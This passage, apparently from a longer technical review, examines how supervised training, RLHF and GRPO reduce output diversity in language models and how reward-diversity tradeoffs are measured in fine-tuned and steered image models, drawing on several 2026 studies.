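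Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, did measure entropy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs, which left its token entropy at 0.184 or 0.024 nats, respectively. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on eight benchmarks by 7.9 points after 2 epochs and 4.9 points after 32. The lower-entropy model again gained less, but it kept learning. It also had larger gradients, which drive each update, than the 2-epoch model throughout training. Its gradients should have been smaller if most groups had lacked a signal.

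Liu and colleagues also repaired the 32-epoch model before reinforcement learning by averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting a small share of its neurons. The repair lowered its score from 10.0 to 5.4, so a developer choosing by the score at that stage would have rejected the repaired model. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the model trained for 2 epochs.

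Two other papers support comparing checkpoints by diversity instead of using a fixed threshold. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* recommends stopping supervised training when diversity peaks, as measured by entropy or overlap between responses. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) reports that models with more varied reasoning after supervised training tend to be more accurate after GRPO, while accuracy at that stage doesn't predict the final result. But more entropy isn't always better. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), which trains models to use a computer terminal, the model with the highest final entropy did not have the best pass@16.

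Collapse can also happen too early for a check at step 150 to catch it. *What Broke & Why* describes a GRPO run on hard software engineering tasks in which a 14-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats per token in 30 steps. The learning rate was ten times that of the Qwen experiment, so a sensible time to check probably depends on the training settings.

### Variety among correct programs

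Entropy and pass@10 don't measure whether a model's correct programs differ from one another. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared 24 code models with human programmers on 1,000 competition problems, using a score that estimates the number of distinct algorithms in a set of programs. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average and the best model scored 4.84, even though the models wrote 50 programs per problem and a typical problem had only about 25 human solutions. Special prompting brought models up to about 70% of human diversity. The gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone because all the models tested were finished models.

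Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, through each stage of training. They measured diversity by how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. In the version that learned to reason from two teacher models, supervised training removed 62% of the original diversity, and reinforcement learning restored 4 percentage points. Versions that skipped supervised training kept 93%. This is a good reason to check diversity before reinforcement learning, even though the right threshold is still unknown.

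On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 38% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct programs, and that the rest came from a decrease in wrong ones.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning itself, training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of coding problems. They compared 200 programs per problem using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores changes such as renamed variables, and scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between programs. The table gives average changes from the starting models.

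| Reward | Pass@1 (points) | Pass@10 (points) | Pass@100 (points) | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each correct program | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.046 |
| At least one correct program in the group | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | +0.123 |
| Each correct program, plus JPlag diversity | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | +0.298 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered diversity on 57% of the 2,745 model-problem pairs and raised it on 36%. The loss was common but small. Adding a reward for diversity produced more varied correct programs and a higher pass@10 than rewarding correctness alone in all nine combinations of model and problem set, and a higher pass@1 in seven. The correctness-only runs were therefore well inside the tradeoff frontier, and they did not need to lose diversity to reach their accuracy.

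JPlag compares the structure of programs, so it can count two versions of the same algorithm as different. A model rewarded for such differences may learn to produce them, but the higher pass@10 suggests that at least some of the added variety was useful. In a shorter experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model on MBPP, Le Bronnec and colleagues tried an entropy bonus instead. Diversity rose only from 0.301 to 0.302, and pass@10 fell from 85.3% to 82.8%.

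## How much diversity loss a gain in accuracy requires: games and chat models

The code models trained for correctness alone lost more diversity than their accuracy required. But some loss is unavoidable, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers has fewer answers to choose from. If the number of good answers is known, a short calculation shows how much of the loss was needed for accuracy and how much more training added.

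### Ten possible moves

Suppose a player picks at random among ten legal moves. The entropy of the choice is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Training then raises the player's accuracy, the probability of choosing a good move, to 0.9. Entropy is now highest if the player spreads that 0.9 evenly over the good moves and the other 0.1 evenly over the bad ones. With k good moves out of n and an accuracy of p, the maximum is

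H_max = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + p log k + (1 − p) log(n − k).

| | One good move | Four good moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of random play | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Highest entropy at an accuracy of 0.9 (nats) | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| Loss that this accuracy forces (nats) | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| Highest entropy at perfect accuracy (nats) | 0 | 1.39 |

Reaching the same accuracy requires losing three times as much entropy when only one move is good. Now suppose four moves are good, but the trained player makes the same good move 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly over the six bad moves. Its entropy is 0.50 nats, so it has lost 1.80 nats. Reaching 90% accuracy required losing 0.55 nats, and training removed the other 1.25.

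The forced loss also grows faster as accuracy rises. With four good moves, raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 forces a loss of 0.02 nats, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 forces a loss of 0.22 nats. A model that starts below the maximum entropy may lose no entropy at first, like the four-answer policy whose entropy rose when its rarest answer earned the reward.

### Tic-tac-toe and three variants

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, compared trained models with this maximum in ordinary tic-tac-toe and three less familiar versions. One adds six cells to the usual board, one uses the corners of two joined cubes, and in one a player wins by marking four cells that form a square on a 5×5 board. A search program finds all the best moves in each position. (On the 5×5 board it looks only four moves ahead, so "best" is an approximation there.)

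They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the program's moves. This training is supervised, with accuracy in place of reward. The maximum applies to any policy, but the path a model takes under imitation may be a poor guide to its path under reinforcement learning.

Sha and colleagues used two training sets with the same positions and the same number of examples. One gave every best move in a position. The other repeated the first best move on the program's list, so a position with four best moves appeared four times with the same answer. On each set, they trained one model to answer directly and another to write an analysis of every legal move first.

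They tested each model after 1, 6, 12 and 18 epochs (1, 4, 8 and 12 for the 5×5 game), on 200 positions per game, half of which the model had trained on. They averaged the formula over the positions to get an upper bound on entropy at each level of accuracy.

With single-move data, entropy fell sharply in the first few epochs, and the models often became nearly deterministic long before they played well. Much of this drop took entropy below the ceiling, so accuracy hadn't required it. Sha and colleagues plot this gap but give no average. The most extreme case was on positions from the training set, where the single-move models that wrote an analysis reached high accuracy with entropy near zero. If a position has four best moves, perfect play allows 1.39 nats of entropy, and nearly all of that would be lost without accuracy requiring it.

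Training on all the best moves kept models closer to the ceiling throughout. When combined with written analysis, it matched single-move training's accuracy on familiar positions and kept much more entropy. Without the analysis, the all-moves models were often less accurate.

Much of the collapse may be successful learning. A model that perfectly imitated the single-move data would always make the same move in a given position, so its entropy would be zero, whereas perfect imitation of the all-moves data would put it exactly on the ceiling.

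The gaps themselves are less reliable because Sha and colleagues sampled only eight moves per position. In the ten-move example, if a player is exactly on the 1.75-nat ceiling, the move frequencies in eight samples have an average entropy of only 1.31 nats. Without a correction, even this player would seem to have lost 0.44 nats unnecessarily.

A smaller problem has the opposite effect. Sha and colleagues seem to assume the same accuracy in every position, which would make their entropy ceiling too low, because a policy with the same average accuracy can keep more entropy by being less accurate where only one move is good. With one position of each kind from the table and an average accuracy of 0.9, the true ceiling is 1.18 nats, compared with 1.15 if accuracy is equal across positions. Neither problem can explain entropy near zero.

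Changes other than fine-tuning also narrowed play. Across tuned and untuned models, having the model write an analysis first lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three both versions were already almost deterministic. Accuracy rose substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. With an automatically optimized prompt, the untuned model played 6 different games out of 200 against a simple opponent, down from 96.

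Raising the sampling temperature didn't restore the diversity lost in fine-tuning. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.727 in the untuned model but by only 0.088 in the tuned one.

### One right answer, many solutions

A grade-school math problem has one correct answer but many correct solutions. A model that becomes more accurate must therefore give fewer distinct answers, but it can still word its solutions differently.

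Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such problems with GRPO and, separately, with supervised training on the model's own shortest correct solutions. GRPO lowered the average number of distinct answers in 32 attempts by 1.30, while supervised training raised it by 0.56. But the GRPO model was also more accurate, at 63.4% against 57.1%, so it had fewer wrong answers to vary. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers from each model, the GRPO model's were only 2% to 3% less varied. Most of the difference in distinct answers therefore followed from its higher accuracy.

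Among correct solutions, the GRPO model's share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower, or 14% after Rath and colleagues trimmed all solutions to the same maximum length. Accuracy may explain part of this too, because GRPO produced about a tenth more correct solutions per problem, and pooling more text creates more repetition. Both models were tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety GRPO's correct solutions lost during training.

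### Stage by stage in a chat model

Many chat requests have a large number of acceptable answers, so improving a model's answers should require relatively little loss of diversity. Early evidence suggested that RLHF caused a large loss. Kirk and colleagues found that it made summaries of the same post less varied and summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Their baseline had already been trained on demonstrations, so the comparison couldn't show how much diversity that training had removed.

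The Olmo 3 results from Karouzos and colleagues include that earlier stage. The table gives the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity. The Think version learned to reason from two teacher models, the Instruct version learned to answer directly from a wider range of sources, and the RL-Zero versions had only reinforcement learning.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
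| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's supervised training increased diversity, although the first two rows both make supervised training look like the stage that lost the most. It started from Think's supervised checkpoint, which had 38% of the original model's diversity, and raised that to 62% with a different dataset. Karouzos and colleagues credit the new dataset's wider range of sources for this partial recovery, though retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

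Diversity changes also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Measured against the original model, Instruct's supervised stage reduced diversity the most on nine tasks, and DPO reduced it the most on six. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

RL-Zero's 93% came with much weaker performance. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the original model's.

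### How much of the loss was bad answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the fall in diversity on six tasks remained when they counted only correct answers. The rest came from removing errors, so it roughly corresponds to the loss that the gain in accuracy requires.

They report that 83% of the fall remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. On three sets of mathematics problems, 57% to 64% remained. On two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, 38% and under 10% remained, respectively.

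The diversity scores listed for the finished Think and Instruct models imply larger shares: 91% to 95% for IFEval, 60% to 71% for mathematics and 62% to 65% for MBPP. The 38% for basic programming is therefore probably too low for these two models, and most of their loss of diversity there would be narrowing among correct programs.

The HumanEval figure is also weak because it mostly compares programs for different problems. The original model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its correct programs come from at most about 23 problems, while the finished models' come from nearly all of them. Easy problems may leave less room for variety.

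On the three mathematics sets, Think and Instruct both kept 45% of the original diversity. They kept less, 39% and 32% respectively, on four open-ended sets of prompts covering general instructions, stories, contested topics and everyday requests. If accuracy forced most of the loss, diversity should have survived better on the open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers.

Some of the diversity lost on open-ended prompts must still have come from removing bad responses. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but the judge preferred the finished models' stories to the original model's about 97% of the time. Nobody has counted how many different good stories the original model could write, so there is no upper limit to compare the 2.6 with.

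When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's written reasoning, the diversity of its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the original model's 0.353. This contradicts their conclusion that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore diversity. But the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference ones fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the regained variety was probably just worse writing.

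### Is RLHF especially to blame?

Around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post that was an early objection to blaming RLHF for mode collapse. It compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised training on highly rated responses, with text-davinci-003, which had RLHF.

Researchers noticed that text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number, but the RLHF model didn't. Across four prompts of this kind, the untuned model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might preserve entropy, while ordinary supervised training has no mechanism for doing so.

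One reader replied that the entropy of the next token was the wrong measure, because a model can have many options at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The reader had also found the RLHF model's poems far more alike than the supervised model's. Conjecture accepted that the effect was hard to measure, and added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had since given an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

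Later work supports Conjecture's point that supervised training can cause collapse. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 open-ended prompts. After supervised training, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most prompts, where 1 is the maximum. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the averages only modestly, and largely the same prompts had the most uniform responses at each stage.

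The reader was right about the measure, however. In Karouzos and colleagues' results for stories, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the original model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a test based on wording would have shown a large gain. The evidence also goes against the argument about the KL penalty, since Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty lowered diversity further. RLHF isn't uniquely responsible for collapse, but a handful of random-number prompts isn't enough to show that it adds nothing.

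Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that supervised training mostly reveals sameness that the model already had. They asked the original Llama 3.1 8B model to complete metaphors about time. With a plain prompt, the answers varied widely, but when they put "Sure! Happy to help" in front, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

They also added one invented metaphor per topic to the supervised training data. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. Metaphors comparing the topic to food had no effect when added once, but a food metaphor for time did when it was repeated five to seven times. Teaching the model a new habit is therefore possible, but harder than strengthening an existing one. The test covered five topics and one model.

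If an assistant-style opening can narrow the original model's answers without training, the diversity loss attributed to supervised training depends partly on how researchers prompted the original model.

### A formula or an ordering?

These studies don't support a fixed ordering of stages, let alone a fitted curve. Supervised training removed most of Think's diversity but restored some of Instruct's. In Rath and colleagues' experiment, it made answers more varied.

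Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity because, with enough data, supervised training moves a model's diversity towards that of the data. They measured the average similarity of two independent model responses to the same prompt and compared it with that of two human responses.

On survey questions, three of the four models began with 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level of similarity, and training brought all four close to that level. On coding problems, the models began between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level, and both those above it and those below it moved closer to it. This also fits the game results, where the single-move data contained no variety for the models to learn.

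Skobelev and colleagues prove a bound as well. Let C be the probability that two independent responses to a prompt are identical. Then

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data‖model).

The KL divergence here runs from the data to the model, whereas the penalty in RLHF runs from the tuned model to its starting point. The bound guarantees that a model that imitates its data closely enough will also match its diversity, but the required closeness is unattainable for long responses. Guaranteeing a difference in diversity of no more than 0.1 requires a KL of 0.01 nats over the whole response, which for 500 tokens is 0.00002 nats per token. The bound also doesn't include reward or accuracy, so it can't be used to calculate how much diversity would be lost for a given gain in either.

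The entropy ceiling from the games is a function of accuracy with no fitted constants. But it gives only the most entropy a policy could keep, and the trained models kept anywhere from almost none to nearly that maximum. Predicting how much entropy a training run will keep would require a second formula for the gap below the ceiling, perhaps based on the number of epochs or the variety of the data, and none of these studies fitted one. For tasks where a program can list the good answers, a developer can calculate the ceiling before training and measure the gap at each checkpoint, using far more than eight samples per prompt.

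## Reward and diversity curves in image models

Researchers have measured reward and diversity in image models at several points and plotted one against the other. They cannot calculate the maximum diversity possible at a given reward, because nobody can list all the good images for a prompt. Some plots follow a model through training, and others come from methods that steer a trained model as it generates images.

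### How a reward tunes an image model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a fixed number of steps, often 15 to 50. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the current noisy image as input and predicts a slightly cleaner image. A flow model works similarly, but its network predicts the direction in which to move the noisy image. Both can add a little fresh noise at each step. If they add none, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image.

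The added noise makes each step a random choice with a known probability. GRPO needs this so that it can raise the probability of the steps that led to images with above-average rewards. A common reward is PickScore, which was trained on data from people who wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked the one they preferred.

A KL penalty preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded images, but PickScore almost never gives two images exactly the same score. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image.

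### Measuring how much images differ

Liu and colleagues draw 40 images for each of 40 prompts and report four measures of diversity:

- DreamSim diversity uses a network trained on human judgments of similarity to turn each image into a vector. The score is the average squared distance between the vectors of two images from the same prompt.
- CLIP diversity is the same calculation with vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
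- Recall is the share of the original model's images that fall close to some image from the tuned model.
- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images. Ten images with nothing in common score 10, and ten copies of one image score 1.

The table gives three of these measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CADS adds noise to the prompt during image generation, without training the model. GARDO is a version of GRPO designed to preserve diversity.

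| | DreamSim | Recall | Vendi | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.748 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
| CADS | 0.781 | 0.66 | 83.2 | 0.232 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.29 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.27 | 42.1 | 0.618 |

GARDO scores better than the KL penalty on DreamSim but worse on recall and Vendi, so which method appears to have the better curve can depend on the diversity measure.

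Recall also acts more like a measure of distance from the original model than of variety. CADS produces more varied images than the original by the other two measures, but its recall is only 0.66 because its images have moved away from the original's.

The original model's Vendi score of 79 is higher than the number of images per prompt, so the calculation must pool images from different prompts. A model that drew the same image every time for a given prompt could still score up to 40, because the prompts differ. DreamSim diversity better reflects the variety a user sees when asking for several versions of one picture.

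Liu and colleagues tested four combinations of model and reward. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO raised DreamSim diversity slightly in all four and raised the reward in three. Kirk and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with summaries.

### Why there is no token entropy to plot

At each denoising step, the model draws from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean, and a fixed schedule sets the spread, σ. For an image made of D numbers, the entropy of the step is

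(D/2) log(2πeσ²),

which doesn't depend on the mean. Tuning changes only the mean, so this entropy stays constant even if all the images come to look alike.

A one-number "image" shows how this can happen. The model draws a starting value x from a standard normal distribution, then outputs a·x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a = 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 1. If tuning lowers a to 0, the output no longer depends on the starting value, and its standard deviation falls to 0.1. The entropy of the outputs falls by 2.3 nats, but the entropy of the step doesn't change.

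KL divergence can be computed for diffusion models. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that adding up these terms over all the denoising steps gives the KL divergence between whole denoising paths.

The KL between paths can be far larger than the KL between finished images, because many different paths can lead to the same image. In the one-number example, the path KL is 50 nats and the KL between final outputs is 1.8. A large KL in an image-tuning plot may therefore reflect a change in how the model reaches its images more than a change in the images themselves.

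Measuring image diversity takes much more computation than recording token entropy, since Liu and colleagues need 1,600 finished images for each point on a curve.

### Curves from successive checkpoints

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about 45 common animals, with PickScore as the reward. They saved the model at intervals and measured the reward and diversity of each checkpoint. Reward rose and diversity fell as training went on, so the checkpoints form a downward-sloping curve. Liu and colleagues call such curves Pareto frontiers, but each one is the path of a single training recipe.

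Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the images to train on. In both, the model generates 16 images per prompt and trains on eight of them. "Reward-concentrated" sampling keeps the tightest cluster, made up of one image and its seven nearest neighbours by DreamSim distance. "Reward-contrasted" sampling keeps an image and the seven farthest from it. Despite the names, neither method uses the rewards to choose images. They found that tight clusters tend to have higher average rewards and smaller differences in reward.

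The concentrated rule gave the better curve. At matched reward, it had between 8.56% and 30.77% more diversity, depending on the measure. At matched DreamSim diversity, it had 37.74% more reward.

It seems odd that training on similar images preserves variety. Liu and colleagues suggest that images with extreme rewards make the policy narrow too quickly, and that the concentrated rule filters them out. Another possibility is that a tight cluster contains small variations on one composition, so the update does little to favor one composition over another. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

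When the model generated 16 images and trained on all of them, it reached a DreamSim diversity of 0.468 and a reward of 0.536, compared with 0.582 and 0.730 under the concentrated rule, so the extra images did not cause the improvement. The rule took 28% more training time than generating only eight images.

The percentage gains in reward depend on the baseline. A reward of 0.730 is 36% higher than 0.536, but the original model already scored about 0.265, and the gain over that score is 71% larger. Each matched comparison describes only one point on each curve, and the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Liu and colleagues list only one random seed for training, so it is unclear how much the curves would vary between runs.

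Their full method, DRIFT, adds prompt noise during training and a diversity bonus to the concentrated rule. It improved on the average of five or six rival methods by every measure, but the gains varied a lot. With PickScore, the average DreamSim gain was 36% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 15% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The largest diversity gain was 81%, for recall on the newer model, where DRIFT scored 0.17 and the rivals scored 0.07 to 0.14. The original model's recall is 1, so DRIFT still lost most of the original coverage.

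Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the diversity bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but it requires the diversity term to be zero at the end of generation, which it isn't. By their own calculation, the bonus over a whole generation adds up to the diversity of the finished image, so a policy that gives up a little reward for more variety can score higher overall. The bonus can therefore change where training eventually ends, as well as the path it takes.

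Checkpoints from one run mix the effects of reward strength and training length. *WTF?!* (2026) separates them by retraining a text-to-image model at reward scales spanning a fourfold range and comparing the results after the same number of steps.

### Reward against KL

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare image-tuning methods by reward and KL. They show that more than a dozen methods train the network towards the same kind of target, which is the original model's prediction plus a push towards higher expected reward. The methods differ in how they estimate this push and how strongly they apply it at each denoising step. Lee and colleagues use this result to redesign four existing methods and compare each new version with the old one.

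One of the four, TempFlow-GRPO, estimates the push by drawing six continuations of the image from each denoising step. Estimates from late steps are noisier, so the redesign drew four continuations at the first step, rising to ten at the eighth, and none at the last. The redesign reached a given reward in less computing time, but its curve of reward against KL was about the same.

The redesign in another method, PCPO, gave more reward at the same KL, so the curve itself moved. Constants fitted to the old version would have stayed roughly right for TempFlow-GRPO but not for PCPO. The two cases used different models and rewards, so it is hard to predict which changes to a recipe will move the curve.

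The other two methods gained reward faster after the redesign, and Lee and colleagues describe the tradeoff as competitive. For one of them, VGG-Flow, the KL is undefined, so they plotted the squared shift in the mean of each step instead. This measure isn't divided by the noise, so VGG-Flow's curve can't go on the same axis as the others.

Lee and colleagues give no tradeoff curve for their most striking result, in which a redesigned method scored 0.97 on GenEval at about a fifth of the older method's estimated training cost. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Lee and colleagues took the older method's scores from a published graph, which didn't include KL divergence.

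These comparisons measure how far a model has moved for a given reward, but not how alike its images have become. *VARD* (2025) compares images directly and reports that images from its method stay closest to the original model's as reward rises. This comparison also does not measure how much the images differ from one another.

### A minimum reward for every image

Zhai and colleagues' method, SatisDive, keeps the model frozen and steers four images at once as the model generates them. The measured curves therefore describe sampling, not fine-tuning, but the accompanying theorem applies to any policy.

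The theorem concerns the policy p_ρ, which is the original model's distribution without the images that score below a reward floor ρ. The argument has three steps:

1. Raising the floor removes more images. If removing images never increases diversity, then a higher floor can't increase it.
2. Any other policy that always meets the floor, and has a finite KL from the original model, can use only images that p_ρ also uses. It therefore can't be more diverse.
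3. A policy that guarantees a higher minimum must drop some of the images in p_ρ. If dropping images always costs diversity, it must be less diverse.

So no policy can do better than p_ρ on one quantity without doing worse on the other. Among policies that meet the floor, p_ρ also has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

The proof relies heavily on a measure of diversity that depends only on which images are possible, not on how likely they are. A policy that draws one image 99.9% of the time and spreads the rest over everything else counts as fully diverse. By this measure, tuning under a KL penalty never loses diversity, since every image keeps some probability. Such tuning also never raises the guaranteed minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the kind of collapse Liu and colleagues measured.

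The experiments use average DreamSim distance, which doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because removing a very common composition can increase it.

#### The measured curves

At several points during denoising, SatisDive estimates how each of the four finished images will look and scores the estimate. It sets a cutoff a fixed distance Δ below the best score. It then mainly pushes images below the cutoff towards higher reward and images above it away from each other. Late in denoising, it replaces an image that still lags behind with a copy of a better one, and the remaining steps can make the two differ.

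The table shows results on 499 prompts for SANA-1.6B, a flow model, with ImageReward as the reward model. The floor is the original model's median score. FK steering and VASR are competing methods that repeatedly copy the more promising images during generation.

| | Worst of four images | DreamSim | Share above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.41 | 0.706 | 50% |
| FK steering | 1.06 | 0.254 | 63% |
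| VASR | 1.23 | 0.046 | 65% |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.658 | 67% |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.633 | 70% |
| SatisDive, Δ = 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.591 | 74% |

Lowering Δ improves the worst image but reduces diversity. Going from the original model to Δ = 0.75 raises the worst score by 0.72 and lowers DreamSim diversity by 0.048. Going from there to Δ = 0.3 raises the worst score by only another 0.16 and lowers diversity by another 0.067, about six times as much diversity lost per unit of reward.

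Zhai and colleagues also varied the strength of FK steering to trace its curve. At the same DreamSim value, SatisDive's worst image scored up to 0.70 higher than FK steering's on SANA and, with a different reward model, up to 0.43 higher on FLUX.1-dev. They interpolated linearly between FK steering's measured points and did not extrapolate beyond them.

The measured curve differs from the frontier in the theorem. Under p_ρ every image would be above the floor, but with SatisDive only 67% to 74% were on SANA and 55% on FLUX. A developer could sample from p_ρ exactly by redrawing each image that fails until it passes. Getting four passing images for a prompt takes eight draws on average if half of the images pass, and 400 if 1% pass.

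Copying seems to explain most of the tradeoff on FLUX. The average worst score was 8.58 without copying, almost the same as the original model's 8.60, and DreamSim was slightly above the original's. When copying was added, the average worst score rose to 9.39 and DreamSim fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Copies stayed much more alike than other pairs, with an average distance of 0.195. Removing the push for diversity lowered DreamSim only from 0.56 to 0.54. The rest of the method contributed more on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 64% of images passed the floor even without copying.

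A curve can also look good because of a flawed reward. When Zhai and colleagues generated 16 images at a time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS, a rival method, raised the worst ImageReward score from −1.19 to 1.20. But DAS lowered the average score on HPSv3, a reward model it hadn't optimized, from 5.74 to −3.48, while SatisDive raised that average to 6.75. Liu and colleagues' main curves lack this check because their reward axis shows the score they trained on.

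### Plotted curves and a formula that didn't fit

None of these studies fits a formula to its curve of reward against diversity or KL. No other study of image tuning seems to have fitted one and tested it on unseen results. For language models, Gao and colleagues (2022) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) give such formulas for reward and KL.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) comes closest to a tradeoff law for image models, but it predicts one accuracy measurement from another. It uses a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with GRPO on the GenEval reward. Bhatnagar drew 32 images for each of 398 new prompts from the original and tuned models, and two automatic judges decided whether each image matched its prompt.

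If the tuned model were the best policy for a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty, fine-tuning would raise the log-odds of a correct image by the same amount on every prompt, so the original model's accuracy on a prompt would predict the tuned model's. The average increase was 1.80, which multiplies the odds by about six. A prompt that the original model gets right 10% of the time should rise to 40%, and one at 50% should rise to 86%.

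This formula predicts an overall accuracy of 61.5%, but the tuned model reached 68.0%. The constant came from the same prompts, so the formula doesn't fit even the data used to set it. Sampling noise leaves 69% of the variation between prompts unexplained. Gains were larger where the original model was weaker, especially on prompts that specified where one object should be relative to another, such as to its left.

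Coverage held up better than in many of the language-model comparisons. The tuned model's lead fell from 26.8 percentage points with one attempt to 11.8 with 32, but the original model never overtook it in that range. With up to 128 attempts, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original didn't and missed 3 that the original solved (5 under stricter written rules for judging the images). Given 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of those 20. A model with high coverage could still draw correct images that all look the same.

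Without a fitted formula, a curve shows only what a run has already done. If a run has reached a reward of 0.6, a developer can find out how varied the images will be at 0.8 only by continuing to train and measuring another 1,600 images. The developer also has no constants to carry over from one model to another or to compare between methods. DRIFT's average DreamSim gains of 36% on one model and 15% on another suggest that percentage gains don't transfer either.

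There are too few published points to establish a tradeoff curve. A straight line through SatisDive's two mildest settings on SANA predicts a worst-image score of 1.32 at the strictest setting's DreamSim value, close to the measured score of 1.29. This match is weak evidence because the two mildest settings differ by only 0.025 in DreamSim and each value has a margin of error of about 0.015, so the slope of the line could easily have been very different.

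A developer could predict the reward-diversity curve without fitting anything by adapting Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method for estimating the largest possible reward gain. Applying the same weights to images from the original model would give both a weighted average reward and a weighted average distance between pairs of images, and varying the strength of the weights would trace the curve. The curve would describe the best policy under a KL penalty rather than a real training run, but researchers could test it against the checkpoints they already measure.
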